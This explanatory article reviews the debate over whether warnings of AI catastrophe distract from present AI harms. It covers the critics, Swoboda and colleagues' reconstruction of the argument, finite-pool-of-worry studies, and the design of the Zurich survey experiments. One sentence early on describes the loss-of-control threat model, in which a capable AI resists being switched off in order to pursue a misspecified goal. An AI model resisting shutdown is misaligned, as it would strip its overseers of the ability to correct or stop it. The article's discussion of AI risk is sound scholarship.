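# Does warning about AI catastrophe reduce concern about present AI harms? The experimental evidence

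## The claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to a possible catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) reduces concern about, or action on, the harms AI already causes. Critics of catastrophic-risk warnings have made this claim since at least 2016. It became common in public debate in 2023, when heads of AI companies and leading scientists signed a joint statement about the risk of human extinction, and became prominent again in September 2026 after a new round of warnings. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports no consistent sign of the effect.

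### Two kinds of risk

In this debate, a catastrophic risk is a risk that AI causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) document that both critics and believers use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" almost interchangeably. They would reserve "existential" mainly for extinction, although some philosophers also apply it to a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

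People who warn of AI catastrophe describe two main routes to extinction. The first is accident or misuse. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones, and people fear that someone will do the same with pathogens. The second is loss of control, in which a system far more capable than people pursues a goal that its makers specified badly and resists any attempt to switch it off, because being off would prevent it from reaching that goal.

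Present harms are the damage that AI does now or is starting to do, such as bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job loss. Hoes and Gilardi call them "immediate risks". Crawford and Calo (2016) gave some early examples. ProPublica had found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged by software that American judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A system for predicting complications of pneumonia recommended sending asthma patients home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared among the "required further care" cases in the system's training data.

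Some topics involve both present harms and future dangers. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful language models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger in the letter, they named a version that was already hurting people. They contrasted a future flood of machine-made propaganda with the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They contrasted the automation of every job with the situation of workers who were paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT.

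### The claim from 2016 to 2026

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of this claim in *Nature* in October 2016, the same week as a White House report on the future of AI. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, but that there was no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on people. Meanwhile, they said, hypothetical situations dominated public debate, above all a machine intelligent enough to rule or destroy humanity. They criticized researchers and, to some extent, the bodies that fund them. They inferred that the speculation contributed to the neglect of present effects, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

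The dispute grew much more intense in 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors objected that doomsday talk feeds a race among nations to build AI, which benefits technology companies, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation.

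The philosopher Huw Price drafted a reply with Matthew Connelly, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and published the final version alone as *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss AI catastrophe. He also asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Price answers the editors' dismissal well, but he only partly answers the charge of distraction, because he grants that time and money are finite.

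Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the charge more harshly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They listed present harms: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They wrote that corporate laboratories produce pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The magazine printed the essay in 2024 under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". In May 2026 Bender told the BBC much the same about AI companies, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

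The argument continued after the Zurich experiments. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then joined calls to slow AI development. On 14 September Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The science writer Philip Ball published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) the same day, and in October he argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that society had let the AI industry set the terms of the debate.

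Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds a milder view. On 2 November he told Madison Mills of Axios, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he complained that the subject left no room for problems already on their way, such as AI's effect on jobs. He wants policy that steers companies towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

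Several of these critics conflate a claim about motive, that companies warn of extinction *in order to* distract, with a claim about effect, that the warnings *do* distract. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed the first claim in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is decent evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they distract, because sincere warnings can also draw attention away from other subjects.

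### The argument premise by premise

Few critics set out their reasoning in steps. Swoboda and colleagues did so for them, assembling a plausible version from editorials, blog posts and interviews without pinning it on anyone in particular. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation that released the 2023 pause letter, so the group is not a disinterested one.) They call the result the Distraction Argument:

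1. Discourse about existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the discourse has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

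The conclusion is that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment did rise, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that fear of extinction drove the increase. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Some of the extra money could also pay for work on present harms.

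Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the prominence of AI executives to power and resources they had regardless of the debate over extinction. On legislation, they cite politicians who acted on deepfakes and other current problems while that debate was going on.

Swoboda and colleagues' argument about corporate framing has become less convincing. They found limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, and gave two examples from 2024. Google's chief executive publicly called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its image generator "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. In September 2026 the heads of three large AI developers cited existential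 risk in public, so it is now harder to say that companies do not talk this way. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to escape regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it.

All this weakens premise 1 but does not refute it. Talk of extinction may still have contributed to the investment boom, even if there is another explanation for it, and one governor's bills or one executive's apology do not show what a whole legislature or industry attends to.

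The objection to premise 2 would defeat the argument even if all four effects were real. Premise 2 holds only if attention and resources are zero-sum, so that whatever goes to catastrophe is taken from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues argue that they need not be zero-sum, and that concern about extinction may even draw attention to other risks, since many different failures could lead to extinction. They concede that *some* distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about current systems might prioritize removing bias and toxic material from training data, while one worried about extinction might think that measure useless.

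Both premises are empirical, but experiments can test only part of them. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to ten years with or without extinction talk, so premise 1 has to rest on the historical record. They can, however, test the zero-sum assumption behind premise 2 on individuals. If it holds, someone who has just read a warning about catastrophe should care less about present harms than someone who has not. The reconstruction contains no premise about what ordinary people worry about, which is a curious gap because the popular complaint is so often about the public's attention.

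### Individual and institutional displacement

Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself. He and Kapoor wrote in their reply to the pause letter that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks. Two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that harms already under way should come first, and that extreme future risks should be part of the conversation but not dominate it.

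When the Zurich paper came out in 2025, Narayanan wrote publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had already dropped it more than a year earlier and said so in talks and on podcasts. His retraction is useful mainly because he distinguished two versions of the worry. One concerns the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, and the other concerns the coalitions of advocates who influence public policy. He thought that events had not borne out the second version either, but that judgement rests on the record of policymaking, not on the experiments.

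The first version is *individual displacement*, a change in one person's concern. The second is a form of *institutional displacement*, a change in what news media, funders, campaigners and lawmakers work on. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a newspaper drops an investigation of biased hiring software to make room for a front page on extinction. Its readers may come away more worried about AI of every kind, including biased software, even though the investigation was dropped. Conversely, the public could lose interest in deepfakes while a legislative committee that already has staff and a timetable continues drafting a law against them.

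Much of the critics' argument is about institutions. Crawford and Calo were worried about research agendas, and Hanna and Bender chiefly about regulators. Mollick's complaint is closer to a claim about individuals, although he too cares about it because of its effect on policy. An experiment on individuals can therefore provide strong evidence against the claim that warnings reduce people's concern about present harms, but little direct evidence against the claim that they distract institutions. It is still informative about institutions to the extent that editors and politicians follow public opinion.

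### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to different respondents and then ask all of them the same questions. Only asking people what they read and what they worry about would not show whether the reading affected the worry. People who follow news about AI extinction probably follow other AI news too, and may worry more about everything to do with AI for that reason.

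*Random assignment* avoids this problem. A computer randomly chooses which text each person reads, so in a large sample the groups are alike, on average, in age, politics, prior opinions and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference.

The *control group* does not get the message under study. In the Zurich experiments, its members saw no headlines. The effect of a message is the average answer in the group that read it minus the average in the control group. When the message is about one risk and the question is about another, this difference is a *cross-effect*. Displacement is a negative cross-effect, in which people who read about extinction express less concern about bias or job loss than the control group does.

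*Preregistration* means that researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Otherwise they could try many comparisons, report only those with favorable results, and claim they had planned to test them all along.

Even randomly assigned groups differ a little by chance. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the text had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A low p-value does not mean the effect is large, and the p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is false.

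The more hypotheses a team tests, the more often luck will produce a p-value under 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69. If all of them had been false, an average of three or four would still have produced p-values under 0.05. Researchers can raise a p-value to account for the number of tests, and the result is called an *adjusted p-value*. In the third Zurich study, existential-risk headlines raised one rating of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The p-value was 0.04 before adjustment and 0.25 after, well above the 0.05 threshold.

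A *confidence interval* gives the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Before any adjustment, the interval for the 0.31 points just mentioned runs from just above zero to about 0.6.

When a study of the distraction hypothesis reports no effect, the width of the confidence interval matters more than the p-value. Suppose one study's interval for the effect of catastrophe warnings on concern about present harms runs from −0.1 to 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and another's runs from −1 to 1. Neither effect is statistically significant, but the first study rules out all but a tiny reduction in concern, while the second's data fit a substantial reduction or an equally large increase.

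## How one worry might push out another

The distraction hypothesis resembles an older idea in the psychology of risk, that people can only worry so much, so a new threat makes them worry less about existing ones. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on climate change, by checking whether people became less concerned about it when a recession, a pandemic or a war gave them something more urgent to fear. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people posted about climate change far less, but surveys mostly found that they worried about it as much as before.

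### Three accounts of what a new threat does

The *finite pool of worry* is the idea that when people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, applied the idea to global warming in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that people protect themselves more out of worry than calculation, so someone who stops worrying about a risk will probably do less about it. She advised climate scientists to consider all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind before frightening people about one. Critics now make a similar point to people who warn of AI catastrophe.

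Her main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers, published with two colleagues in 2004. The farmers faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios, but the second added a seasonal forecast of bad weather. In each scenario, they rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

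The design is neat because the new information concerned only one of the four risks. But Weber mentions no comparison group that did the exercise twice without the forecast, so some of the fall could have come from answering the same question again. She also reports a fall only in worry about politics. If worry had a general limit, worry about supplies and crop prices should probably have fallen too.

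Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, separated worry from attention. Their *finite pool of attention* hypothesis is that when people give more attention to one threat, they give less to others. A limit on attention is easier to believe than a limit on worry, since people's time and newspapers' front-page space are limited. Someone can go a month without thinking about climate change and still be just as worried when asked about it in a poll.

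*Affect generalisation* ("affect" means feeling in psychology) is the opposite of a finite pool of worry. The hypothesis is that fear of one threat makes people feel more vulnerable in general, so they worry more about other threats too.

| Account | Attention to older threats | Worry about older threats |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | No separate prediction, though a fall would fit | Falls |
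| Finite pool of attention | Falls | Need not change |
| Affect generalisation | No separate prediction | Rises |

Either view of worry is compatible with a limit on attention. For example, people could talk less about climate change during a pandemic while worrying about it more. The finite pool of worry and affect generalisation predict opposite effects, but both could operate in the same person, and a study would then measure only their net effect.

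### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a good test of whether one worry pushes out another because it arrived suddenly, frightened almost everyone and had nothing to do with people's earlier opinions about the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, 2021). On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Agreement that climate change is real and caused by people rose very slightly.

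Evensen and colleagues also asked respondents directly which threat was bigger. For the future of the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% chose climate change.

Surveying the same people twice is a strength, because a change in the average can't come from a change in who answered. But everyone lived through the pandemic, so there was no control group. The 14 months between the surveys also included school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubted this, since only about 3% of respondents said that they or a relative had joined the strikes, and people who had heard of these events did not change their views more than others. They suggested instead that climate change had become a "permanent member"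 of many people's pool of worry. If so, newer and less familiar worries, including many about the present harms of AI, might be easier to displace.

*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) also used UK panel data but concluded that concern fell. Beiser-McGrath noted, however, that studies tracking changes within individuals typically find that economic conditions have no such effect. Survey results outside Britain are also mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews earlier work and cites a small decrease in concern in Norway and an increase across several European countries.

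*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) has the most useful data, because it measures attention and worry in the same people. It draws on about 15,000 survey responses from six cities in the United States, Italy and China between December 2019 and August 2020, as well as 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 cases rose, respondents thought less about climate change and terrorism, but their worry about terrorism stayed the same and their worry about climate change rose very slightly. The climate coefficients in the supplement are tiny: each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases went with a fall of 0.01 in thoughts about climate change and a rise of 0.01 in worry about it. The corresponding rise in worry about the economy was 0.06.

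In a separate sample of 5,059 Americans in April 2020, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change, 0.17 more about the economy and 0.07 more about immigration, after adjusting for party, ideology, age and other characteristics. Some people worry more than others about everything, which could produce these correlations even if worry doesn't spread from one threat to another. Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, cite a survey of 539 young British adults in which those who worried more about the climate also worried more about the economy, politics and their relationships. The same pattern would appear if each person had a fixed pool of worry, as long as some people had bigger pools than others.

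The better evidence comes from following the same people over time. Sisco and colleagues found that when a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. If people had a fixed pool of worry, it should have decreased. Something else, such as a bad month or a change of mood, could have raised both worries, so the finding is stronger evidence against a fixed pool than for affect generalisation.

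### Why tweets and surveys disagree

Social media posts suggest the opposite. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, studied Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021. There were nearly 19 million, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). People tweeted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. The yearly totals also fell, even though Twitter had more daily users and the United States had larger wildfires in 2020 and 2021. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that Americans shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

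The disagreement appears even within a single paper. Alongside their survey, Evensen and colleagues collected about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, while their survey respondents barely changed their minds. People really did post less about the climate, since extra pandemic tweets can't easily account for the fall. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, and adding that many to an unchanged number of climate tweets would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%.

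Posting less about climate change shows a loss of attention, though, not necessarily a loss of worry. People choose what to post about, and in spring 2020 the pandemic was more pressing. A survey asks everyone about climate change, whether or not they have thought about it that week, so the question itself brings their attention back to it. On this reading, the tweets and the surveys don't conflict, and together they fit a finite pool of attention.

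Smirnov and Hsieh also measured the emotions in the tweets. When COVID-19 cases rose, the remaining climate tweets contained less fear and anger, as one would expect if people had become less worried. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the analysis to nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and reports the same pattern with three word lists for detecting emotion. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

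But the people posting about climate may have changed. If the most anxious of them spent April 2020 posting about the virus while scientists and government agencies kept posting about emissions, the average climate tweet would have become calmer without anyone worrying less. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time and learn how their owners felt.

Surveys can also miss changes in emotion. Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change was real and serious, and a person can still believe that while feeling less anxious about it from day to day. They recommended that later studies measure emotion more directly. Sisco and colleagues did ask about worry, which is one reason to give their result more weight. Still, anxiety could have dropped briefly in 2020, which would fit the weakening link in the tweets.

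The surveys help assess the distraction hypothesis mainly for individuals, in whom one worry might displace another. The fall in attention is more relevant to institutions, especially news media, where stories compete for space.

### War in Ukraine and smog in Nanjing

War is a harsher test than a pandemic of whether one worry pushes out another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainian adults in September and October 2023, about 19 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Respondents rated the war's impact on their lives from 0 to 10, and 52% chose 10, which meant their lives had changed completely. They also rated how much they worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within the next three years.

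Of the people who gave the war a score of 10, about 56% had high climate concern, compared with about 44% of those who gave it 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek estimated that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the hardest-hit group (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 3.08). Odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common, so 2.35 looks much larger than the gap between 56% and 44%. People who gave the war a score from 6 to 9 did not differ significantly in climate concern from those who gave it 5 or less.

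Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that severe trauma destroys people's basic assumptions about safety, and that seeing power stations and roads destroyed makes other breakdowns easier to imagine. This may be right, but they interviewed each person only once and had no answers from before the war. People who choose the top of one scale may also tend to choose the top of another, which could explain why the link appeared only among those who answered 10. The result counts against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which predicts less climate concern among the people hit hardest, but it is only modest evidence that the war increased concern.

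The clearest recent result in favour of a finite pool of worry comes from China. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, compared a survey of 508 Nanjing residents in 2018 and 2019 with one of 500 in 2022. They asked respondents how frightening smog was, how badly it would affect their health and whether it could kill. Perceived risk was significantly lower in 2022, and respondents were willing to accept dirtier air. On Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, posts from Nanjing about air pollution also declined gradually in 2020 and 2021.

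Cleaner air in Nanjing could also explain the drop in perceived risk. Liu and colleagues estimated each respondent's daily exposure to fine particles and found that it did not predict perceived risk. This check is useful but not decisive, because everyone in the city could have noticed the clearer skies, whatever their own exposure. The two surveys also reached different people. The earlier one was conducted face to face and the later one online, and people may admit to more or less fear when speaking to an interviewer. Liu and colleagues still found a decline after reweighting the samples to match the city's population, but they describe it as a difference between periods, not as proof of cause and effect.

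In 2019 and 2021, the World Risk Poll asked more than 120,000 people each time to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. The share naming a health risk rose from 14.7% to 19.6%, while the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. Each person could name only one risk, so the rise in health answers had to lower the share of other answers, even if nobody had become less worried about pollution.

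Most of these studies compare different times or different people, so they can't isolate the effect of a message. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe two experiments that come closer to doing so, with conflicting results. Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression to Europeans lowered their support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

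### How to read a cross-effect

To interpret a cross-effect, such as the effect of a catastrophe warning on concern about job loss, one first needs the *direct effect*, which is the change in concern about the risk in the message itself. Suppose a warning raises concern about AI catastrophe by 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, about as much as one rating rose in the third Zurich study. The possible results are then:

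- **A completely fixed pool:** concern about everything else falls by 0.30 points in total.
- **Independent worries:** concern about everything else stays the same, so every cross-effect is zero.
- **Generalisation:** concern about at least some other risks rises, so their cross-effects are positive.

Let *D* be the direct effect and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the cross-effects on *k* other worries. If the pool of worry is completely fixed, *D* + *X*₁ + … + *X*ₖ = 0. The share of the new worry that replaced old worries is −(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₖ) / *D*. This share is 1 if the pool is completely fixed, between 0 and 1 if the new worry only partly replaced old ones, 0 if worries are independent, and below 0 if worry generalises.

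A fixed pool of worry is hard to detect because the fall of 0.30 points is a total, which could be spread over several worries. If answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 2.5 points, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would give a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.22 points either side of the estimate. That would probably be enough to detect the fall if all of it came out of concern about job loss. But if it were spread evenly over six worries, each would fall by only 0.05 points, far too little to distinguish from zero. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 points either side would take about 19,000 people per group. Some of the fall could also be in people's worries about money, illness or their children, which a survey about AI is unlikely to ask about.

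So an experiment of ordinary size can't completely rule out a fixed pool. But a fixed pool is much less alarming if the loss is spread across many worries. If the 0.30 points came equally from 30 different worries, concern about biased software would fall by 0.01 points, which hardly anyone would call a distraction. The critics' complaint matters only if catastrophe warnings mainly reduce concern about AI's present harms, and an experiment can detect that.

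A cross-effect near zero can also mislead. If the message did not raise concern about catastrophe, the experiment could not show whether that concern displaces other worries. Displacement and generalisation might also cancel out, although the net effect is enough for someone who only wants to know whether warnings reduce concern about present harms. A point on one scale may not represent as much worry as a point on another, and people who already answered 10 cannot go higher, which can hide generalisation.

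### When both worries are about AI

AI catastrophe and AI's present harms involve the same technology and often the same companies, whereas climate change and COVID-19 are separate problems. Someone who reads that leading AI developers fear losing control of their systems has a reason to trust AI less, and may then worry more about how it screens job applicants or spreads false news. Warnings about catastrophe would then raise concern about present harms even if people had a finite pool of worry, because people could worry less about things unrelated to AI.

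The pandemic data offer some support for this. Sisco and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 rose on social media and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories about it were often also about the economy. A story about AI and extinction might similarly lead readers or reporters to other stories about AI. Sisco and colleagues also found that some people saw COVID-19 and climate change as related, but this did not fully explain why worry about the two rose together.

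A close connection can also make two risks compete. Liu and colleagues point out that people tend to trade risks off when both belong to the same decision, as when they weigh the dangers of nuclear power against those of climate change. Choosing what an AI law should cover first is such a decision. Liu and colleagues also suggest a possible comparison effect, in which smog seems less frightening next to a deadly virus. A biased hiring tool might likewise seem minor next to human extinction. After a catastrophe warning, someone could therefore be more suspicious of AI in general yet rank its present harms lower.

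The climate studies also differ from the AI case because in 2020 an immediate threat competed with a more distant one, whereas the distraction hypothesis requires a distant threat to displace worry about harms that are already happening. Weber argued that global warming did not scare people because delayed and abstract dangers rarely cause strong fear. By that reasoning, warnings about a future AI catastrophe should use up little of people's limited capacity for worry. But she also reviewed evidence that people especially dread hazards that are catastrophic and beyond their control, and extinction caused by AI is both. Her theory therefore doesn't show how much worry such a warning will cause.

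The pandemic also dominated people's lives for many months, while participants in a survey experiment read for only a few minutes. If the pool of worry is limited but usually not full, a brief warning could add a new worry without displacing others, though years of alarming news might still fill the pool.

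## How the Zurich experiments were run

Hoes and Gilardi ran much the same experiment three times in 2024. Participants read five short news items about AI, or none, and then rated how likely and how serious various consequences of AI were. This design shows fairly well whether a frightening headline changes what people say about present harms a few minutes later, but it can't show what happens when news about extinction replaces other news, which is how limited attention would distract people from present harms.

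### What participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly divided them into four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines, each with the opening lines of a story. One group's headlines were all about existential threats from AI, another's were all about present harms, and the third's were all about AI's benefits. The control group went straight to the questions.

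These categories roughly match three of the four "narratives" about generative AI that Gilardi and four colleagues described in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024). One is the warning that AI could escape human control, and another focuses on current harms such as deepfakes. The benefits category matches less closely, because the corresponding narrative, effective accelerationism, also includes the view that development should be faster.

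Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and lead texts in the style of the *New York Times*. Otherwise, one group might have read mostly tabloid stories and another mostly broadsheet ones, and the outlets' tone or politics could have caused any difference in their answers. However, a sober paragraph probably frightens people less than a tabloid front page or a researcher's public resignation. Rewriting also can't make the topics equally dramatic, but that is less of a problem because drama is part of what critics dislike about extinction stories.

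All four groups then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. A factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, separated existential risks from present harms. This matters because if people had a single opinion about how dangerous AI is, concern about one AI risk could hardly displace concern about another.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* called the Zurich finding "rather definitive", but a commenter suggested that news about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Researchers can test this with the same data because the present-harms group also rated existential risks.

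### What changed between the studies

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork (2024) | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the UK and 1,500 in the US | 4,800 in the US |
| Main ratings | Capability | Likelihood and impact | Capability, likelihood and impact |
| Scales | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 for all three, plus 1 to 5 for capability |
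| Statements rated per category | One, chosen at random | One, chosen at random | All, in random order |
| Preregistered hypotheses | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| Label of the distraction hypothesis | H1a | H2 | H2 |

Nobody took part in more than one study. The main change was in the questions. In Study 1, participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who believes that AI could design a deadly virus, but that nobody will use it that way, has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi decided that the question might also be mixing up an outcome's probability with its importance. For Study 2, they wrote separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

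The separate impact rating is important for testing the distraction hypothesis. After reading about extinction, people might be just as sure that AI spreads misinformation but think that misinformation matters less. An impact rating could detect that change, which the capability rating in Study 1 could easily miss.

Based on the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that participants judged capability, likelihood and impact differently, so in Study 3 they measured all three in the same people. They also wanted to see whether the earlier results would replicate. Study 3 is the best of the three for both purposes because it had the most participants and each of them rated every statement, which gives a more reliable picture of a person's views than a rating of one random statement. Study 3 asked about capability on two scales, both to make the results comparable with Study 1 and to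 provide a check, since a real effect should appear on both scales.

None of the three ratings measures how worried people are, so they test the finite pool of worry hypothesis only indirectly. Study 2 included a question about feelings towards AI, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't use it in their published test of distraction.

The experiments measured 19 outcomes. Nine are ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, each for existential risks, present harms and benefits. The others include rankings of the risks, a petition, support for AI policies, AI's perceived power, and false beliefs unrelated to AI. The researchers also asked about the importance of other societal issues, which could show whether fear of AI displaces unrelated worries, but that question isn't part of the published test either.

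Most of the 69 preregistered hypotheses don't concern distraction. Hoes and Gilardi test distraction with seven comparisons between the existential-risk group and the control group: one rating of present harms in Study 1, two in Study 2 and four in Study 3. They also documented what they changed from one study to the next. Adjusting p-values for so many hypotheses makes real effects harder to detect, so the unadjusted estimates also matter when the main conclusion is that an effect is absent.

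### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

A control group that reads nothing provides a baseline of what people think when they haven't just been told anything about AI. But the existential-risk group differed from it both in reading about extinction and in reading about AI at all. If reading any five headlines about AI makes people take the technology more seriously, that would raise ratings of present harms and could hide some displacement. Comparing the existential-risk group with the benefits group avoids this problem, since both read about AI, but good news about AI may itself reduce concern. Neither comparison is perfect, so a result that appears in both would be more convincing.

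Hoes and Gilardi also chose what each participant read. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale Law School, calls this a forced exposure experiment and explains that it estimates the effect a message would have if everyone saw it. The design makes sense because letting people pick their own reading would undo the random assignment.

Requiring people to read a message also gives it an unusually good chance to work. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* (Barabas and Jerit) compared a survey experiment about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, with what the public learned from real news at the time. Most people outside the experiment learned little. Only those whose preferred news source had carried the facts, and those who had been unsure of them beforehand, learned about as much as the participants. If warnings about extinction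 don't reduce concern about bias among people who have to read them, they probably won't among people who scroll past them.

This argument is weaker for people who seek out such warnings. *The Consequences of Forced Versus Selected Political Media Exposure*, a study of 1,967 American adults published in 2019, proposes that having a choice changes how people react to content as well as who sees it. Another comment on the blog post suggests that the Zurich result may hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, since committed members of either camp can be very dismissive of the other's concerns. This is plausible, because someone who has spent years reading about extinction may well have come to regard biased hiring software as trivial, and showing people five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of reading.

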